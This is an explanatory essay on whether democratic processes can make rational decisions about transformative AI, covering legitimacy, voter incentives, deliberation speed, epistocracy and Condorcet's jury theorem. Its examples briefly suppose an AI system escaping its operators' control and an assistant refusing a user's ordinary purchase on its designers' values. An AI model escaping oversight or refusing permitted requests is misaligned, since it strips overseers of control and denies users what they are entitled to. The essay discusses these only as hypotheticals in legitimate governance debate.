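# Can democratic deliberation produce rational decisions about transformative AI?

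## What it means for a society to decide rationally about transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Several companies are trying to build it. Many people, including the head of one of those companies, think society should decide what happens to it. Critics reply that voters know too little and institutions move too slowly. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what "rational" means when a whole society decides.

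### Transformative AI and superintelligence

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, began using "transformative AI" for systems that would cause a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy later conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone found it vague, pointing out that it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution. The vagueness does limited harm, since the term describes the size of the consequences and not a kind of machine, so AI that merely did a wide range of jobs better than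 people might qualify.

The speed of the change is a separate issue from its size. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers warned in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* of an economic transformation larger and far faster than the Industrial Revolution. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have a few years to adapt to AI.

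Superintelligence, the narrower term, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave much the same definition in the 1990s in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that launched a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, sets a lower bar of AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set the bar lower still in September 2026. Their summary of a bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would therefore forbid a machine that equals a competent professional in many fields, which a voter who wants to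 forbid Bostrom's superintelligence might not support.

### What there is to decide

The largest decision is whether to build such systems at all. The institute's signatories want a prohibition that would stay in force until certain conditions hold. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took the opposite view in 2023: in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* it held that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for systems generally smarter than humans.)

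If the answer is to build, someone must settle how fast. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* gives as an example of a "global decision" whether the whole field should slow down as systems come close to improving themselves. A society must also decide who controls the systems. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), contrasted a future in which a handful of companies hold superintelligence with one in which power is spread among people. Finally, a society must decide which values the systems are to follow. OpenAI's rival Anthropic trains its model Claude on a written "constitution". A small internal team wrote the January 2026 version with input from the model and a few outside experts, a process that the political theorist Hélène Landemore complained about that August in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

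These larger decisions involve smaller, recurring ones, such as when to stop a training run, whether a model is safe to release, and when to withdraw one already in use. No parliament could vote on each of them, but a public can realistically decide who makes them and by what rules.

### The claim that society should decide

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that humanity should determine its own future, and that efforts to build AGI called for great scrutiny and "public consultation for major decisions". Altman went further in April 2026, writing that key decisions about AI should come about through "democratic processes and with egalitarian principles, and not just made by AI labs".

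Landemore started from the economists' statement, whose signatories called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act and mentioned society only as a beneficiary. Some people fear that humans will lose control of AI, and others that governments will lose their sovereignty to whoever owns it. Landemore proposes the same remedy for both: "More people, not fewer, need a say before consequential decisions are made." She would begin with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots and add slower citizens' assemblies if time allowed. The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares, who had commented on a draft of OpenAI's 2023 post, thought that design by committee was a bad way to avert the destruction of the world.

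Having a say can mean anything from being consulted to making binding decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for this, modelled on the autonomy levels for self-driving cars. At level 0 an authority, such as a company, decides alone. At level 1 a democratic process informs the authority, which can still decide as it likes. At level 2 the process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. At level 3 the authority has no veto. At level 4 a set condition, rather than the authority, triggers the binding process, and at level 5 the democratic system also decides when and how such processes run. OpenAI promised no more than level 1 in its 2023 phrase. Altman's 2026 wording, read literally, goes further, but he named no mechanism.

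### Four channels

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines a decision procedure as democratic if it is collective and gives participants "a kind of equality" at an essential stage. The definition does not imply that the procedure is a good one. Four channels are relevant to decisions about AI, and they differ most in how much deliberation they allow. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear opposing ones and may change their minds before a decision.

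Mass opinion and elections involve the most people and require the least effort from each. Polls are not binding. An election decides who governs, but voters must weigh AI together with taxes, prices and every other issue in a single vote. They also have little reason to study the issues. The usual estimate of the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election is about one in 100 million, so a person who cares only about the result may reasonably choose to learn nothing, which political scientists call rational ignorance.

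Legislatures are small enough to hold hearings and can make law. Their members are far more likely than a voter to cast a deciding vote, and they answer for it at the next election, so they have more reason to learn about the issue. American states have already legislated on AI. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* (2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among measures that require developers of the most advanced models to be open about catastrophic risks and safety incidents.

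A minipublic is a small group of citizens, chosen by lot to resemble the population, that studies an issue and gives its judgment. A citizens' assembly is a minipublic that meets over several days or months and writes recommendations. A deliberative poll also uses a random sample, but surveys the members before and after briefing and moderated discussion, usually alongside a control group. The philosopher Alex Guerrero argues that choosing officials by lot avoids both the ignorance of voters and the capture of politicians by the rich, since nobody has to win an election. Cristina Lafont objects that an equal chance of selection is a poor substitute for taking part in self-government. The objection has force here, because almost none of the people affected by a minipublic on AI would take part in it.

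Consultations run by companies are the newest channel. Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans for principles in 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public input, and Meta has convened online forums across many countries. These consultations can be quick and very large, but the company chooses the question and usually keeps the power to decide.

### Three senses of "rational"

When critics call the public irrational, they often mean that it gets the facts wrong. Rationality in this sense is accuracy, judged by a standard independent of the decision procedure. For example, whether an AI system can escape its operators' control does not depend on how people vote. Epistemic democracy is the view that democratic procedures are justified partly by their tendency to reach good answers, so its defenders have to show that large groups of ordinary people have that tendency.

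Consistency is a different demand. A group can fail it even if every member passes. The philosopher Christian List shows how in LSE's *Paradoxes*, an introduction on the website of the London School of Economics, with a panel of climate experts. The same pattern fits AI. Suppose that three equal camps vote on three propositions about a new system:

| Camp | It could escape control | If it could escape control, nobody should release it | Nobody should release it |
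|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerant of risk | Yes | No | No |
| Confident in control | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each camp's views are consistent, but majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Better-informed voters would not necessarily fix this, because the inconsistency comes from how the votes are combined. In *The Logical Space of Democracy*, List (2011) proved more generally that, for all but the simplest problems, no procedure can accept every mix of individual views, respect majorities and stay consistent, though a procedure can do any two of these.

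Responsiveness to reasons concerns how a group arrives at its view. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson hold that citizens who impose a decision on others owe them public reasons they can understand. A group that is rational in this sense would have decided differently if the arguments had been different. Discussion does not guarantee this, because like-minded people tend to become more extreme after talking together, an effect called group polarization. Being among people who agree with them may then have influenced their views more than the arguments did.

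These virtues do not always occur together. An electorate that rejected superintelligence only because it disliked technology billionaires might be right about the danger without responding to any relevant reason. A careful assembly might weigh everything its experts told it and still be wrong because the experts were mistaken.

### Facts and values

A society deciding about a transformative AI system has to judge how likely the system is to escape control and what likelihood is acceptable. Evidence can help answer the first question, and an engineer who has tested the system knows more about it than a bus driver does. Answering the second means weighing a possible catastrophe against possible cures for disease, and the engineer has no obvious advantage in doing that.

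Thomas Christiano has built a theory of citizenship on this difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory promising. In it, citizens choose society's aims and leave the means to experts, because people come to understand their values and interests in everyday life, without special training. The prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's signatories want would similarly depend on both experts and the public, lasting until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

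The line between the public's questions and the experts' is hard to maintain in practice. Calling a system "safe" involves a judgment about how much risk is too much, so scientists who certify a system as safe have answered part of the public's question. How fast to proceed is also a question for both, because it depends on what rivals will do and how quickly safety research advances, but also on how much a society would give up to have the benefits sooner. Citizens must also be able to tell whether the experts are pursuing the aims citizens set. Christiano answers that people rely on shortcuts such as parties, unions and the press, which interpret expertise for them. Those shortcuts work less well when many of the best-informed specialists are employed by the companies under scrutiny.

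Experts don't always have the facts either. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that "most expert predictions have been wrong so far", and Tom Cunningham, another organiser of the economists' statement, spoke of driving in fog. Ordinary people have some of the missing evidence. John Dewey argued a century ago that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the trouble is. A worker whose job is changing, for example, knows things about it that researchers in a laboratory don't.

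### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to decide, as distinct from the quality of the decision. If a few engineers secretly disabled every large AI data centre in the world and so prevented a disaster, they would have chosen well without having the right to choose. If an elected legislature, after open debate, permitted a system that went on to cause the disaster, it would have had that right but used it badly. Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions between legitimacy and justice. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents John Rawls as holding that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, and Philip Pettit as holding that a just social order is still illegitimate if the state imposes it in the wrong way.

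Philosophers disagree about how far a decision's legitimacy depends on its results. For instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson, it depends on them entirely, and democracy has no claim to rule if another system works better. This view could justify epistocracy, meaning rule by those with more knowledge, or extra political power for them. Pure proceduralists hold that a fair democratic process makes any outcome legitimate. David Estlund replies that flipping a coin is fair too. He requires a procedure that does better than chance, and is the best available or close to it, on grounds acceptable to every qualified point of view. But he also rejects epistocracy, partly because any test of expertise would probably favour people of similar background, who share the same biases.

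Emergencies are a hard case for all these views. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have asked whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing. Those who fear superintelligence would say the threat is large enough. But the evidence about what to do is much more contested, and the argument for bypassing the public is weak unless that evidence is robust.

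It is also unclear which public has the right to decide. Arash Abizadeh argues that foreigners should have a say in a country's border policy, since the border coerces them as well. By the same reasoning, if one country voted on a technology that could upend every other country's economy, the decision would be legitimate within that country, but its legitimacy elsewhere would be doubtful.

### Questions for the cases

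To compare cases as different as a lay panel that ruled on genetic engineering in 1976 and a survey of American voters about superintelligence, one has to ask the same four questions about each. The first is who decided, including who chose the question and who was left out. The body that deliberated is often not the one that decided. The second is what they knew and from whom they learned it. The third is how long they took, relative to the time in which a decision could still make a difference. The fourth is whether the result bound anyone. Ovadya and colleagues' levels give a rough answer to this last question, and a recommendation that officials could have ignored but adopted in full should be classed separately from one they never acted on.

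The hardest question is how good the decision was. Later events have answered this for some older cases, at least on the facts, but not for most decisions about AI. Those decisions can only be judged by whether the participants got the known facts right, reached consistent conclusions and were influenced by arguments. Hindsight can also mislead, since a sensible gamble may end badly. The fair comparison is with what the other available deciders, such as a company board, a ministry or a panel of specialists, would have done with the same evidence at the time.

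## The argument that public discussion is not an adequate plan

The critics of leaving transformative AI to society include economists, philosophers and AI-safety researchers, and none of them makes the whole case alone. Their claims fit together as an argument with four premises:

1. Voters have little reason to learn about AI, so many of them will judge it from ignorance or from false beliefs.
2. Public discussion takes longer than AI takes to change.
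3. A call for discussion names no action that would make AI safer.
4. Wider participation has costs of its own.

The critics conclude from these premises that public discussion is not an adequate plan. This conclusion is modest, because public discussion could still be part of an adequate plan. To show that somebody else should decide instead, the critics would also have to argue that somebody else would decide better.

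### What a vote is worth to a selfish voter

A single vote changes a US presidential election only if the voter's state would otherwise tie and the winner needs that state. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) multiplies the probabilities of these two events, using state forecasts from the week before the 2008 election. It estimates that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, while voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado each had a chance of about 1 in 10 million.

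Suppose that one candidate's AI policy would leave a voter $100,000 better off. If her vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, its expected value to her is about a sixth of a cent. In New Mexico, where the chance is 1 in 10 million, it would be one cent. An evening spent reading about AI is worth even less, since it makes a difference only if it changes her vote. If voters care only about themselves, the case for rational ignorance is hard to fault.

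The economist Bryan Caplan thinks ignorance explains too little about voters' mistakes. If people had merely failed to learn about a subject, they would be unsure of their views, and their mistakes would be scattered enough to largely cancel out. In "The Myth of the Rational Voter" (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan argued that voters' mistakes about economics lean the same way and that voters hold their mistaken views confidently, even angrily. In one survey, 47% of non-economists called "too many immigrants" a major reason why the US economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all. In another, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, and only 14% named Social Security.

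In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan calls his explanation "rational irrationality". People indulge in pleasant beliefs when they lose little by doing so. If the better policy is worth D to a voter and her vote has a probability p of being decisive, her expected loss from voting on a false belief is p times D, which is almost nothing when p is near zero. People set such beliefs aside when acting on them would hurt their own interests. Caplan's students got angry when he told them that excessive wages cause unemployment, but none of them asked for a million dollars on a job application. Stalin let ideologues wreck Soviet genetics but protected Soviet physics from them because he wanted an atomic bomb. On this account, a voter who likes to think that no machine could rival a human, or that the subject is a billionaires' plot, loses almost nothing by continuing to think so.

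Caplan's theory applies to AI more easily than his evidence does. He measured the public's errors by comparing its views with those of economists, who agreed with one another on the questions he used. AI specialists disagree about the largest risks, so the same method cannot show whether voters worry too much or too little. His critics also doubt that voters choose their errors, and think that most are simply mistaken. Good briefing materials might correct an honest mistake, but voters who hold a belief because it is pleasant need a reason to care whether it is true.

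### What it is worth to a voter who cares about others

In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan changed one assumption of the selfish calculation by considering a voter who cares a little about everyone else. Suppose the better AI policy would bring $100,000 to each of 330 million Americans, and she values a stranger's gain at 1% of her own. Each stranger's gain is then worth $1,000 to her, and all of them together are worth $330 billion. Divided by 60 million, that is $5,500, which easily justifies a trip to the polling station.

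The result holds in large countries because the number of people who benefit grows with the population about as fast as the chance of a decisive vote shrinks. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, presents with approval the philosopher Toby Ord's lower bound on that chance. In an election with n voters and an underdog whose chance of winning is q, the probability that one vote decides is at least roughly 2q/n. Ord assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. If the peak lies on the favourite's side, the probability of each result rises from an underdog landslide to a tie, so a tie is at least as likely as the average result in the half where the underdog wins. With 150 million voters and an underdog who has one chance in four, the lower bound is 1 in 300 million, and the public-spirited voter's $5,500 falls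 to $1,100. The formula covers only elections decided by a single count. Gelman notes that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million, though up to 20 million people vote there.

This reply justifies voting better than it justifies learning. An election bundles AI with every other issue, so suppose there is only a 1% chance that the result changes AI policy in the way the voter hopes. Her $5,500 then falls to $55. If studying the subject has a one in ten chance of correcting her vote, studying is worth $5.50, which might justify half an hour of it. US agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, a hundred times the $100,000 in the example, so studying would be worth $550 to a voter who thought the policy would decide whether everyone survived. But she would have to study the subject to find out whether the stakes are that high.

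Caplan and Gelman disagree less than they seem to. Caplan agrees that voters are not selfish and that they support what they believe is best for society, but he objects that they don't check those beliefs. He also cites poll taxes, which cut turnout substantially, as evidence that people do not act as if a vote were worth thousands of dollars. Gelman says only that voting can be rational in a close election with high stakes, and he doubts that people vote because of such calculations.

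The incentive also depends on the size of the group. If each of the other 100 members of a 101-member panel were equally likely to vote either way, they would split evenly about 8% of the time. If the outcome were worth $100,000 to a member, her vote would then be worth about $8,000 to her, even if she were selfish, provided that the panel's decision was binding. If officials followed the panel's advice one time in ten, her vote would be worth $800. Caplan's example of a hiring committee shows that even in a small group, a member who backs the wrong candidate harms all her colleagues and bears only part of the harm. But the gap between the harm she bears and the total harm is millions of times smaller than in a national election. The first premise is therefore a much stronger objection to mass opinion than to minipublics or legislatures.

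### Engineers and shareholders

Some people who worry about AI have used Caplan's theory to explain how a society could end up in a catastrophe that nobody wants. Most citizens cannot change the outcome, so they believe whatever suits their self-image or ignore the subject. For a shareholder in Alphabet or Nvidia, a small but definite gain from AI outweighs a danger they cannot affect. An engineer at an AI company who speeds up the research might raise the probability of human extinction by 0.001%, and could reasonably treat that as zero when their career is at stake. Only a few company heads, politicians and key employees make choices that matter much on their own, and some of them may be willing to risk catastrophe for private gain.

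The engineer's case shows how far private and social costs can diverge. If a life is valued at $10 million, an extra 0.001% chance of death costs the engineer about $100, far less than a month's salary. Across eight billion people, the same added risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

If the first premise is applied consistently, then it also counts against the people who now make the decisions. Engineers have a strong reason to learn how their systems work, since their jobs depend on it, and this gives them an advantage over voters on that subject. But they have much less reason to think hard about whether the work should go ahead. A board that profits from a release is in a similar position.

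### Whether discussion is too slow

Anton Korinek warns that societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, which strengthens the second premise. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found in 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the latest part of that record. The table applies those two rates to the time that three democratic processes took.

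| Process | Time taken | Growth in task length, doubling every seven months | Growth, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from introduction to signature (2025) | 9 months | 2.4 times | 5 times |
| Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, from first session to referendum (2016–2018) | 18 months | 6 times | 23 times |
| France's citizens' convention on climate, from first session to law (2019–2021) | 22 months | 9 times | 45 times |

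Task length is only one measure of ability, and it covers only software. Still, if a French-style convention began by studying the best current systems, those systems would be long out of date by the time its recommendations became law. Even California was slower than the table suggests, because an earlier bill, SB 1047, was vetoed in September 2024. Counting that bill, the state took about twenty months to pass a law on the most advanced models.

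Most of the time passed after the discussion had ended, however. The Irish assembly spent five weekends on abortion and voted in April 2017, and the referendum came thirteen months later. The French convention finished in June 2020, after about nine months, and the government and parliament took another fourteen. A minipublic whose recommendation took effect automatically unless an authority vetoed it would avoid much of this delay, but officials would have less time to catch its mistakes.

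The objection is also more serious for some decisions than for others. An assembly could not decide which models a company may release next month, but it could decide who must approve a release, or what a company has to prove before training a system that can improve itself. A rule based on a system's abilities still applies when a new model comes out, though it may cover the wrong abilities.

The pace of AI development is also one of the things to decide. If governments can slow it, a shortage of time for discussion is a reason to do so. Critics who think competition between companies or countries makes slowing down impossible have a stronger case against discussion, but that case depends on their claim about competition, not on how long discussion takes. Regulators and expert commissions face the same shortage of time, and only the companies can easily keep up with AI, because they set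 its pace.

### Whether discussion names an action

When OpenAI called for "public consultation for major decisions" in 2023, it did not say who would be consulted, about which decisions, or what would happen next. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, raised this in his comments to Sam Altman on the draft. He agreed that humanity should determine its own future and that nobody should try to control the world behind closed doors. But he objected to "design-by-committee" in the short term, and compared equal access to early AGI to putting a nuclear bomb in every household. The line about consultation seemed to him likely to win applause without committing anyone to anything, though he added that a more detailed proposal might ease his doubts.

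Soares also accepts that the will of every human being should count in deciding where superintelligence takes the future, but he distinguishes this from settling the matter by a vote. People tend to merge the two ideas when they talk about democracy. He would expect a bad result if everyone voted for a favourite form of government and a superintelligence then imposed the winner.

His preferred way of counting everyone is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. A machine would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes that agreed with one another. A voter might support a prohibition today because she does not know that a safe design exists, or oppose one because she does not know how the systems fail. Yudkowsky's procedure would look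 for the view she would have if she understood the subject, rather than her current view, which is what a ballot records.

This plan has the fault Soares found in OpenAI's draft, but to a greater degree. Nobody knows how to calculate what humanity would want under ideal conditions, and the public could not easily check a machine that reported the answer. Soares thinks nobody should design such a system under time pressure, or switch one on alone after becoming convinced it is right. He would accept people secretly building technology to stop a dangerous project if governments failed to respond. But he wrote that people who think their powerful inventions put nobody at risk are often wrong, which is a good argument for letting others check the inventions.

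A plan needs to specify who will act, what they will do and roughly when. "Society should decide" specifies none of these, so the third premise is true of that slogan, though not of every discussion. A legislature debating whether developers need a licence for the largest training runs is considering a specific action, as is a citizens' assembly that must decide for or against a moratorium. Discussion is a way of choosing between plans, and it works badly when nobody has proposed one.

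The premise also treats reasoned discussion as the whole of democratic politics. The political scientist Henry Farrell disputes this in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. He argues that the great hope for democracy is to moderate struggles for power so that they end in civil peace, more fairness and some good policies, and that it was never likely to replace those struggles with disinterested debate. For example, a union that wins a contract clause on automation has changed what happens with AI, even if the country never agreed on a plan.

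### What participation costs

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. The first of its five objections is that the demand rests on weak grounds, because it meets no real need for legitimacy. A bank that buys software to sort loan applications does not obviously need a public mandate for it, any more than for its other software. Himmelreich also thinks that participation would duplicate existing governance, such as the laws and agencies that cover lending.

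His remaining objections concern the effects of participation. It uses up resources in a way that leads to injustice. Evening meetings, for instance, favour people with free time and childcare. Participation is also morally short-sighted, so it creates moral problems of its own. Finally, it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that inspire it. If a bank's software discriminates against a loan applicant, she needs the loan or compensation, and taking part in a design workshop gives her neither.

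These are good objections to consulting the public about every algorithm, but they are weaker against public control of transformative AI. No existing agency has a clear mandate to decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, so a public decision would duplicate little. A project that might kill people who never agreed to it also plainly needs legitimacy. Cost matters less when there are only a few decisions and each affects everyone. The worry about oversights remains, since people outside the process, such as foreigners and future generations, have the most to lose if the participants forget them. Himmelreich himself wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which for AI might mean a regulator that publishes its reasons and answers to elected representatives.

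Others defend participation more directly. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, class eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but allow that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in public spaces, weighs the burdens of participation against the consequences of harmful or illegitimate systems, including lost trust and later repairs. It answers the objection that citizens lack expertise by giving residents power over aims and acceptable risks while experts advise within those limits. It concedes that organised interests can capture a participatory body, and they would have a strong incentive to do so for a technology worth trillions of dollars.

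### Whether democracies can check concentrated AI power

A more radical objection is that the quality of public discussion hardly matters, because the state can no longer enforce the resulting decisions. Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, comes close to this view. Large companies move easily across borders, while the authorities that police them are small, poorly funded and confined to one territory. Governments also buy the companies' surveillance and security systems, and may not want the public to examine them closely. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI adds a further difficulty. A court can decide whether a company broke the law by copying books to train a model. But an AI agent that reasons and acts without its programmers is not a legal person and does not respond to punishment, so the distinction between legal and illegal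 cannot be applied to it.

Veitch's best example is an agent that runs on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers, and controls its own money. A court may have nobody to summon. But for now, identifiable companies train the most advanced systems in very large data centres, and the law can place duties on those companies without treating the model as a person, just as it makes a dog's owner liable for bites. SB 53 does this. If such systems escaped their owners' control, Veitch's description would fit them much better, and a public that wanted to prevent this would have to act beforehand.

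His argument does not support authoritarian government, since he holds that even the strictest authoritarian states are no more able than democracies to restrain the technology. If he is right, replacing voters with a strong ruler would not solve the problem.

### Giving more power to those who know more

Epistocracy is the most direct response to ignorant voters. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares an electorate to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a defendant because they disliked him, nobody would think he had to accept the verdict. Brennan argues that citizens have a similar right not to live under high-stakes political decisions made by an incompetent body. He discusses several alternatives, including a voting exam, extra votes for the well informed, and a council of knowledgeable citizens with the power to veto laws. Under another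 alternative, everyone votes and takes a short test of basic political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate how a population with the same mix of incomes, races and sexes would have voted if everyone had scored full marks.

That last scheme resembles a modest version of Soares's idea, since both aim at what people would want if they knew more. It also corrects for background, which partly answers David Estlund's worry that any test of expertise would favour people of similar background. But somebody must write the test, and the questions that matter most for AI, such as whether current safety methods will work on much stronger systems, have no agreed answers. A test confined to agreed facts, such as who controls the Senate, might be a poor guide to a person's judgment on those disputed questions.

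Caplan's remedies include a council of economists with the power to strike down "uneconomical" laws, and an extra vote for college graduates, which Britain allowed until 1949. Loren Lomasky replied in Cato Unbound's *Caplan's Republic* (2006) that Caplan, an economist, was partial to economists, just as Plato had been too fond of philosophers. An AI researcher who wants AI researchers to decide is open to the same suspicion. Caplan also sees a practical obstacle, since a majority is unlikely to vote to reduce its own power.

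AI might change this debate, because a sufficiently capable and impartial system could govern better than any group of experts and would avoid the usual complaints about their bias. Sean Donahue concedes in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that the common objections may not apply to government by AI, but he raises a deeper one, that such a government would deny peoples the chance to achieve something morally good together. A nation that ended an injustice through its own politics could claim an achievement that would not be its own if an AI had ended the injustice. The objection would carry less weight in an emergency that threatened a people's survival, since they would have to survive to achieve anything more.

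### Comparing the real alternatives

Defenders of democracy often answer its critics by asking who would do better. An essay from Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, accepts that democratic institutions are highly imperfect but argues that control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse. It treats democracy's current troubles as a reason to put more effort into democratic control.

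Caplan has a good answer to the simplest form of this reply, Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others. His Cato Unbound essay argues that nobody would accept the same defence of the free market as an answer to air pollution. People criticise and regulate markets without calling for socialism, and they can limit democracy without calling for dictatorship. It is therefore more useful to compare possible deciders for each kind of decision than to compare whole forms of government.

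Caplan would leave more decisions to markets and private choice, because a buyer who gets the facts wrong usually suffers for it, while a voter's mistake has almost no effect on that voter. That reasoning fails for a dangerous AI system, because most of the people it would harm are neither its makers nor its customers. By Caplan's own logic, such a system is like air pollution, where the polluter bears only a tiny share of the harm and economists usually favor a tax.

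An AI company's board knows far more about its models than voters do, and it can act within a day. But it also profits from going ahead, and its rivals may gain an advantage if it stops. A ministry answers to elected politicians but depends on the companies for much of its information. Independent specialists can test a system without having a financial stake in it, though they may disagree about the results and have no special claim to decide what risk is acceptable. None of these groups is clearly better than the public in every respect. The critics' argument therefore shows that a public without access to specialists' knowledge would judge the technical questions poorly, but not that any one of these groups should decide alone.

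### The argument from coercion

Some defenders of democracy think that people should have a say even if it doesn't improve the decisions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines this idea for choosing the rules and values that an AI system must follow. Reasonable people disagree deeply about values, so nobody can justify the rules just by showing that they are correct. Letting everyone affected take part in choosing the rules might justify them instead.

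For Steingrüber and Baum, the danger is coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove of eating it, the designers may be coercing the user through the assistant. To argue for democracy on these grounds, its defenders must show that AI rules can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts could not prevent or justify it without such a process.

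Each of these claims is open to objection. The user is coerced only if she has no easy alternative, such as using a second assistant or walking to the butcher. Experts could therefore prevent the coercion by making sure that people always had a choice of differently designed systems. They might also justify their rules with a method for handling moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by its plausibility and picking the action with the highest weighted score. Democratic procedures also lack a full justification, since "free and equal voting" already assumes values that somebody may reject, and a vote cannot justify its own rules. People may also agree on too little to regulate an AI system effectively. Steingrüber and Baum ultimately favour mixtures of expert judgment and public input, together with safeguards against AI monopolies.

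Their criticism relies heavily on people being able to switch to another assistant if they dislike the one they have. That option disappears when the decision is whether to build superintelligence, because nobody can switch to a world without it. A risk of death is not coercion in Steingrüber and Baum's sense, because it does not restrict what people may do until something goes wrong. But a few people would still be imposing that risk on everyone else, who could refuse it only through politics.

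## What mathematics says about the judgment of groups

According to the argument from coercion, people should have a say even if they judge badly. Epistemic democrats go further and claim that large groups of ordinary people tend to judge well. They often cite mathematical theorems in support, and their opponents cite some of the same ones. Hardly anyone disputes the algebra, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the theorems' assumptions fit real voters and, in this case, decisions about AI.

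### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that vote between two answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, and that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is then

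P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those k form a majority.

Suppose people vote on whether a new AI system could escape its operators' control, and each is right 55% of the time. Among three voters, all three are right with probability 0.166 and exactly two with probability 0.408, so the majority is right about 57% of the time. Larger groups do much better, unless their members are slightly worse than a coin toss:

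| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Bryan Caplan's claim that voters tend to err in the same direction implies that, on some questions, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If AI is one of those questions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose wrongly.

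By the same formula, five specialists who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct answer by majority vote with 84% probability, the same as 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time. Adding two of those voters to the five specialists lowers the figure to 81%, because the two are less accurate and too few for their errors to cancel out. Adding a thousand raises it to 99.9%. On Condorcet's assumptions, a small committee should therefore choose its members carefully, but a very large electorate can be more accurate even if each voter is less reliable.

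### Shared sources of error

Independence is much harder to achieve than it looks. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but their votes can still depend on evidence they have all seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, concepts and surroundings among the common causes that make people right or wrong together.

Suppose all voters rely on one published safety test of an AI system. The test is misleading 30% of the time, and every voter is then wrong. When the test is sound, each voter has an 80% chance of being right. Overall, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 69% of the time, and no group of any size can pass 70%. Each voter is right 56% of the time on average, and putting that figure into Condorcet's formula would wrongly suggest that the majority in a group of 1,001 is almost infallible. Even if a misleading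 test only lowered each voter's accuracy to 45%, the majority in a very large group would still be wrong almost every time the test misled.

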